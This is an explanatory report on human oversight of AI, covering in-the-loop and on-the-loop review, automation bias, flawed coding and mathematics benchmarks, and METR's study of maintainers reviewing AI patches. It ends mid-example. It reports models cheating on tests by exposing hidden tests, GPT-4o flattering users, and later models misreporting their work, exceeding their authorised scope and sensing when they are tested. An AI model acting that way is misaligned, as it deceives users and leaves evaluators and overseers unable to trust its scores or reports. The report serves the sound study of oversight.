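# Human oversight of AI systems: what people catch that automated metrics miss, and where human review fails

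## What human oversight means and which jobs it covers

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor a system, judge its output and intervene to reduce harm. Examples include a radiologist checking the findings of a scan-reading program and a programmer approving each command before a coding assistant runs it. Organisations rely on it to catch faults that their tests do not measure and to halt a system that goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Much of what researchers know about human oversight comes from older work on pilots and plant operators.

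The term "human oversight" long lacked a settled meaning. In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre, to try to define it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which presents the resulting framework, defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

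The word "deliberate" excludes bystanders, because an organisation has to assign the role to someone and train them for it. The clause about effectiveness excludes even a reviewer who reads every output but prevents no harm.

Gaube and colleagues illustrate the definition with a program that searches head scans for bleeding. The radiologist who uses its flags to reach a diagnosis is doing the task. The senior radiologist who audits those diagnoses is overseeing it, as is the safety officer who watches for drift, meaning changes in the program's accuracy over time. One person can hold several of these roles, as the first radiologist does when she overrules a wrong flag and so acts as an overseer.

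### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, an output or action takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The paper distinguishes the two by what happens if the person does nothing, since no output gets through a gate but a system with a switch keeps running.

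Designs that look almost alike can count as different kinds of oversight. A human is in the loop when the program waits for the operator's approval before acting, and on the loop when the program acts unless the operator vetoes it within a short time. One machine can use both. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver objects.

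A person on the loop doesn't have to watch the system live. Some overseers read the logs afterward and adjust the system for future decisions, but this comes too late for the decisions already made. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that this delayed review will become more common because it scales better as systems become more autonomous. Other overseers set the system's operating limits in advance and revise them as they see how it behaves.

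The distinction matters most for AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many agents put the user in the loop by issuing permission prompts, which are requests to approve an action before the agent takes it. Johann Laux said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that once systems act on their own recommendations, people tend to end up on the loop instead. A gatekeeper model is an AI model that takes the person's place in allowing or blocking another system's actions.

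Baum and Laux would reserve the word "oversight" for the on-the-loop role. On their account, someone who must approve every decision is part of the process, and someone who clicks "approve" without judging oversees nothing. Approval without judgment is plainly no safeguard, but whether careful approval counts as oversight is a question of usage. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg gives some support for the wider usage in a talk included in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' record of the Dagstuhl seminar. She lists approval of outputs alongside monitoring among the kinds of involvement that serve oversight's aims. The wider sense also suits AI agents better, because their users approve actions and watch the results in the same sitting.

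### Evaluation before release and oversight in use

People also judge AI systems before release, and this evaluation is easy to confuse with oversight. Evaluators use a sample of cases to decide whether the system as a whole is good enough. Overseers decide whether a particular output or action should go through while the system is in use. Doctors could do either job. Ten doctors who grade 500 sample answers in the month before launch are evaluating the system, while one who reads an answer before it reaches a patient is overseeing it.

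If an evaluation finds that a system is right in 98% of cases, the system may be well worth releasing, but the evaluation can't show which of tomorrow's patients will be among the other 2%.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight while a system is in use as potentially the most consequential stage, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. One of its examples of a system facing conditions it couldn't handle is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The system's training data had underrepresented such conditions.

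For agents, testing covers even less of what may happen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. Testing long sequences thoroughly also costs more than most organisations that deploy agents can afford.

### Automated metrics and contextual errors

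Evaluation leans heavily on automated metrics. An automated metric is any score that a computer produces without case-by-case human judgement. Four kinds come up constantly:

- A unit test is a short program that checks one piece of software against a known answer. If a program computes drug doses at 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a unit test might enter a weight of 20 kilograms and pass if the program returns 500 milligrams.
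- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them, which lets people compare systems. A thousand multiple-choice questions from medical examinations would make one, with the percentage of correct answers as the score.
- An A/B test splits users at random between two versions of a product and compares the results. A company might give half its users a new version of a health chatbot and see which half presses the thumbs-up button more often. Users do press the button one by one, but nobody examines whether each answer was right.
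- A model judge is an AI model that grades the output of another model. A hospital might have one model summarise patients' letters and a second mark each summary from 1 to 10 for accuracy.

Benchmarks also become saturated over time, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

All these scores can miss a contextual error, which is an output that meets its formal specification but is wrong for the situation where someone will use it. Suppose the drug in the dosing example is a penicillin, and the 20-kilogram patient is a child with a penicillin allergy. The program correctly calculates 500 milligrams and passes the unit test, but the child must not have the drug. A nurse who has read the child's notes can catch the error.

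The hospital should add an allergy check to the specification. Contextual errors would then be those that the new specification still doesn't cover. The danger is that people stop looking for errors once the tests pass. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct because it had passed its unit tests.

### Detecting, deciding and stopping

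An overseer may have three separate jobs: detecting a problem, deciding what to do about it, and stopping the system if correcting a single output is not enough. Gaube and colleagues use slightly finer steps (monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene) and illustrate them with a radiology department. A radiologist notices that an AI program has flagged a scan wrongly, judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override the program, and changes the report. If such mistakes form a pattern, the clinical lead can suspend the program for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. Article 14 of the AI Act, as Langer, Lazar and Baum summarise it, covers much the same abilities. Overseers should be able to interpret outputs, decline to use or override them, and halt the system safely.

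An override here means a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Stopping a system requires more than an override. It requires stop authority, which is both the recognised power to halt the system and the technical means to do so.

People can hold one of these jobs without the others. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, whatever faults its members might have found. Accountability, the duty to explain a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences, can also fall on people who had no part in detecting or stopping problems.

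Detection is the easiest of the jobs to measure. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses it with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise. The hit rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because one who flags everything has a perfect hit rate but also flags every correct output.

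A reviewer's flags become less reliable as errors become rarer, even if her skill stays the same. In a hypothetical example, she reads 200 outputs, of which 20 contain errors. She flags 15 of the 20 errors (a 75% hit rate) and 18 of the 180 correct outputs (a 10% false-alarm rate), so nearly half of her flags are right. If the system improves until only 20 of 2,000 outputs contain errors, the same rates produce 15 correct flags and 198 false ones. Now 93% of her flags are mistaken, and a colleague who receives them has more reason to ignore them.

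Reviewers can also stop checking for themselves and rely on an automated system's recommendation, or on the lack of an alert. This tendency, called automation bias, lowers the share of problems they catch and leaves no trace in the workflow.

### The ironies of automation

The worry that good automation makes people worse overseers is older than modern AI. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them, and he must also take over when something abnormal happens.

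The operator is then badly prepared to take over. Physical skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has been monitoring an automated process may handle it like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve well only what they use often. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. A takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so he needs more skill than usual.

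Bainbridge described the job of monitoring as "very boring but very responsible". Drawing on vigilance experiments, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

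Her most radical point was that if designers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so no operator can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. This limit matters most where the specification is complete. Contextual errors lie outside the specification, and for those, asking whether the result seems acceptable may be the right check, provided the reviewer still knows the work well enough to answer.

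Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for part of each shift, or practise on simulators if that was impractical. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. She based her argument on other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own. Mitchell and colleagues extend her argument to AI agents, where they describe the evidence as still emerging.

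### What makes oversight effective

The Dagstuhl paper describes three forms of successful oversight, each more demanding than the last. An overseer may take over when the AI system fails, find and correct its errors, or rely on it selectively enough that person and system together outperform either alone.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has the means to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it (epistemic access), control over her own actions (self-control) and the will to do the job properly (fitting intentions). Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, explain self-control as not being tired or drunk, for instance.

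Gaube and colleagues turn this into five conditions that an organisation can check. Three concern monitoring. First, the relevant information has to be available in time. If the screen shows the dose but not the allergy, even a careful overseer can't catch the problem. Second, the overseer has to detect the information, which a cluttered interface or a lack of training can prevent. Third, she has to interpret it correctly, and her earlier experience and how serious she thinks a mistake would be will affect her interpretation.

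The remaining two concern intervention. The overseer must be able to act, which takes permission, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with anyone who shares the duty. The intervention must also be feasible, meaning that some available action would address the risk before the harm occurs and with acceptable downsides. Sometimes no such action exists. For example, a driver cannot veto an emergency brake that works faster than humans can react. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may also be infeasible for systems in which many AI models interact. They suggest that people may also have to set limits for such a system before it starts.

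## Why good automated scores can hide a bad system

Companies that build AI systems rely largely on automated scores to decide what to release. A high score can mislead them if the benchmark is too easy for the systems it compares, if its tests are faulty, or if it doesn't measure a quality users need.

### Saturation

As systems approach the top of a benchmark, the differences between them become small compared with chance variation. The usual measure of that variation is the standard error. If a system passes a share p of n tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of the work that the benchmark stands for, the standard error of the pass rate is

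√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 tasks and a pass rate of 95%, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or just under one percentage point. If two systems both score near 95% and are measured independently, the difference between them has a standard error √2 times as large, about 1.4 points, because both scores are uncertain. A two-point lead, say 96% against 94%, is a difference of ten tasks out of 500. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much in about one comparison out of seven.

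Developers can often make a more precise comparison, because they usually run both systems on the same tasks. Suppose that both systems fail 18 tasks, only the first fails another two, and only the second fails another 12. The scores are still 96% and 94%, but the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.7 points, and the lead is probably real. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell which situation applies.

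Chance variation is larger in the middle of the scale. At a pass rate of 50%, the same difference would have a standard error of 3.2 points. Scores near the top are a problem because they leave little room for a real difference, since no system can beat a 95% pass rate by more than five points.

Failures also become less reliable evidence of a system's faults as systems improve. Good systems solve most of the well-designed tasks, so a growing share of their remaining failures comes from tasks that nobody could pass as written.

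### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, but not the unit tests, and must write a change that solves the problem. A change passes if the tests for the fix now succeed and the tests that succeeded before still do.

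To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, and kept 500. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that only 5% to 10% of those tasks were still flawed. Brand and Denain examined by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%. They deliberately judged strictly to get an upper bound.

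OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The audit found material problems in 59.4% of these tasks.

This percentage applies only to tasks that OpenAI picked for their difficulty. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks, so the true error rate by its standard is at least 16%, which is still well above Epoch's upper estimate. The two teams selected their tasks differently and may have disagreed about what counts as a flaw. OpenAI also had far more people read each task, and more readers tend to find more flaws.

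Most of the faults made correct work fail. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool use Python's type hints. Its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that solved the problem but gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

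These faults limit the highest achievable score. If no ordinary solution could pass the 82 tasks, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so it may have been close to the limit even though there still seemed to be plenty of room for improvement.

Some models passed faulty tests because their training data contained the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorised material, and used a model to grade the output. All three reproduced the original fix or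 the exact wording of certain tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone.

Some faults in the benchmark therefore lowered SWE-bench Verified scores while memorisation raised them, and nobody could work out the net effect from a score alone. The audit was also better at finding the faults that lower scores, because OpenAI looked at tasks its model had failed. Tests that let bad code through would mostly be among the tasks that models appear to solve. Brand and Denain had warned that a change can pass the supplied tests and still introduce new bugs, which a project's maintainers are more likely to catch in review.

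### Audits of SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July. Pass rates on the new benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

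For this audit, OpenAI ran an automated filter over the whole benchmark, which flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Two groups then reviewed those tasks separately. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before looking at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

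The engineers and the agent-assisted review differed most on tests that check too little. This is the flaw that makes a bad system look good, because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named it as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Both figures may be too low, because neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not selected.

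Faulty tests had probably already inflated the scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points. A system that scores 80.3% must have gained at least ten points on broken tasks, by passing with incomplete work, guessing requirements that the prompt left out, or having seen the answers.

Such errors occur even in benchmarks that experts write and check. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics that Epoch AI runs with funding from OpenAI. Many of the problems would take a researcher hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch promised a thorough human review before it published new scores. A month later it released a corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according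 to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

The damage depends on what someone used the score for. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the correction raised all the models' scores but left their ranking mostly unchanged. If so, a buyer choosing between two models would have lost little, but someone using the scores to judge how much advanced mathematics the models could do would have underestimated all of them.

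The top tier of the corrected benchmark is still small. It has 43 problems, two of them public, and a single answer changes the score on the 41 private ones by 2.4 percentage points.

### How the scoring of cheating changed METR's estimate

Even when a test is sound, people still have to decide what to count. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

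METR reports a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day. METR finds the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on these tasks.

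GPT-5.6 Sol often passed by breaking the rules. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained concealed code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR's estimate depended on how it scored those attempts (METR, 2026).

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
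|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behaviour. Counting the cheating attempts as failures suits a user who needs the work done by the rules, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly if the loophole had been closed. Counting them as successes shows how often the model can get past an automated checker. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which made the interval too wide to be useful.

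METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though it said their review had changed none of its conclusions.

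METR also had to find the cheating before deciding how to score it. If it had missed those attempts, they would have counted as successes, and the model would have looked far more capable than METR believed it was.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A score can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the first users to try it had liked it.

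OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

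Nathan Lambert, who writes about training methods, thinks OpenAI trained a separate model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward was too easy to over-optimise. He argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that reinforcement learning with several rewards always improves the simplest one. Agreeing with people is an easy way to earn a thumbs-up. OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its reward signals, so outsiders can't check how much the one based on thumbs ratings contributed.

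Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual reviews. Results were generally good on its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. It then gave the update to a small share of users in an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report that engineers had tested several candidates this way. Four employees told them that users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

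The A/B test could not have exposed the problem, because OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval and then tested whether users approved. Flattery would raise both the new reward and the test results. No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy either, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, explicitly discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

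OpenAI also had a check that relied on expert judgement. Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the new model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that this model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these subjective impressions against the update's good numbers, and it launched the update, citing the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI's account also describes more serious behaviour, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation.

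By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

An overseer who can restore an earlier version of a model still needs to know whether that version is safe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version before HH, from late March, was also sycophantic, but OpenAI wanted to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT in 2025. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that developed over weeks or months.

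OpenAI said the launch was the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to stop a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.

### How much weight testers' misgivings deserve

The obvious lesson is that OpenAI should have listened to its testers, though the evidence for a general rule is weaker than this case suggests. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote at the time that the company's biggest miss was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

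Accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the model, HH, had felt off to the team. The reporters describe HH as too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

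Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem in the channel but never recorded it as a formal finding. In that case, the testers saw the fault clearly, but OpenAI's process failed to get that information to the decision-makers. If OpenAI's version is complete, the decision-makers had only a vague unease to weigh against many favourable measurements. Neither account is impartial, because the employees were speaking months after a public embarrassment and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake.

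The testers also look more reliable in hindsight. People remember this warning because the launch went badly, and they have no reason to remember an uneasy tester whose model turned out fine. Lambert points out that weird models are common in AI development and that it is very hard to tell what, if anything, is wrong with one. He also quotes Jeff Bezos's remark that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, but he gives no count of how often this holds for AI models.

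A hypothetical example shows why such a count matters. A company prepares 20 updates, two of which have a serious flaw. Its testers feel uneasy about both of these and about six of the 18 sound ones. Their hit rate is 100% and their false-alarm rate is 33%, but only two of their eight warnings are right. Someone who heard only about the two flawed updates would think the testers were always right.

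The company might still be right to act on every warning. Blocking all eight updates would cause six needless delays and prevent two bad releases, which is worthwhile if a bad release does more than three times as much harm as a delay. That seems likely when there are hundreds of millions of users and the update only adjusts the model's personality. But this calculation requires both rates, and OpenAI has published neither for its testers.

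When testers have misgivings about a model, a company can delay the launch for a few days, ask them for examples and write a test for the behaviour they describe. In this case, a sycophancy test would have been an obvious choice because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes a later OpenAI report in which researchers noticed unhelpful behaviour that automated monitors had not flagged, then built a test that confirmed it.

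### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over the model's behaviour. The company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said publicly that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. But according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had become less prone to "laziness", meaning that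 it gave up less often when a task became hard.

The public evidence suggests that test results were the main reason for scrapping Astra 6.1. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, though the newspaper did not name them. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) also attributes the decision to poor results on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. None of these accounts mentions testers who objected while the scores looked good.

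Jain spoke of a trade-off, so a person at OpenAI still had to judge that less laziness did not make up for more deception. Staff may also have designed the two evaluations after noticing the behaviour themselves, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

In this case, therefore, OpenAI kept its 2025 promise to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It had also promised that qualitative signals could block a launch when the metrics looked good, but this case did not test that promise because GPT-6.1 Astra's metrics were bad.

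OpenAI kept the underlying base model for later versions and later released GPT-6.2 Astra. The newsletter thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, which is OpenAI's safety report on the model. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas where Jain had found that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

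The system card also reports more signs that the new model could tell when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its scores overstate how well it will behave in use. METR had raised a related concern about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating was at least easy to see. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

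## Work that passes its tests and fails expert review

Researchers can find out what automated tests miss by asking experts to review work that passed the tests. Open-source software suits this kind of study because every project already has experts, called maintainers, who are responsible for it. A developer who wants to change a project's code submits a pull request, which contains the proposed changes (the patch) and a description of them. A maintainer then merges the patch into the code or asks for changes.

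In March 2026 METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI had stopped reporting a month earlier.

### METR's study of three projects

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

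The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests (the sum of METR's counts for each model) and 31 had failed. METR included the failed patches to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the 27 tasks those patches addressed, so METR assumed that a maintainer would reject any patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit suggests that the tests reject good work more often than this, although OpenAI had picked its tasks for their difficulty.

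For comparison, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, some of them years earlier. METR told them that some patches were written by people, but not which ones. They may have guessed in some cases, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember an old patch.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where the projects normally handle pull requests. METR asked them to review as usual, with two exceptions. The projects' automatic checks couldn't run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches themselves, which made it easier for the agents to get approval.

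### Adjusting for disagreement between reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, even though their own projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model that produced acceptable patches for 34% of the tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%. The automated scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

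The maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones after the adjustment (standard error 2.7 points) and 34.9 points below without it. These two gaps imply an average score of 57.6% from the tests and 22.7% from the maintainers, and the adjustment raises the maintainers' average to 33.4%. By this calculation, about 42% of the patches that passed the tests would fail review for reasons other than ordinary disagreement between reviewers. METR describes this share as roughly half.

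The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its standard error is 6.8 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The gap would shrink to about 16 points at 55% and grow to about 30 at 81%, so the maintainers would be stricter than the tests in either case.

The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. If they recognised some of the human patches and approved them with less scrutiny, 68% is too high a standard and the adjusted AI scores are too low.

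Many of the disagreements over human patches were about finishing touches. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%. METR therefore tried a more lenient rule that accepted any patch rated above 80%, and about 85% of the human patches passed. The models' scores under this rule were still only about half their test scores, so disagreements over finishing touches can't explain the gap.

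METR has much weaker evidence that the gap is widening. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automated ones. The gap itself appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points on scikit-learn to 43.1 on pytest.

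### Why maintainers reject working code

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The patch failed on core functionality (it had bugs or didn't fix the reported problem), broke other code in the project, or had poor code quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Bugs can affect anyone who uses the software, while poor code quality mostly slows down the next developer. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors, so the maintainers were not just objecting to style.

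The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

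METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an earlier and smaller study, gives a finer breakdown of faults because reviewers could record several for each patch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

| Fault | In the 4 patches that passed the tests | In the 11 patches that failed |
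|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% of those that needed any |
| Formatting or typing problems | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Patches that passed the tests were much more likely to work, but they had the other faults about as often as patches that failed. The finding that none of the 15 patches was mergeable is weak evidence about what the tests missed, because 11 of them had already failed the tests. Only the other four are informative, and if half of all passing patches were mergeable, all four would still fail review about one time in 16.

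METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed its tests. The original maintainers took an average of 1.3 hours to do these tasks, so even an unmergeable patch could save them time. The estimates are rough, and the reviewers were not maintainers of the projects.

#### A patch that passed 26 tests

One of the four came from a task for stdlib, a large JavaScript library. Computers may store what a reader sees as one character, such as a family emoji, as several units. A program that cuts text by counting those units can split the emoji. The task was to write a function that cuts text by counting the characters a reader sees. Given emoji of a tulip, a pizza slice and a pointing hand, for example, it should be able to return just the pizza slice.

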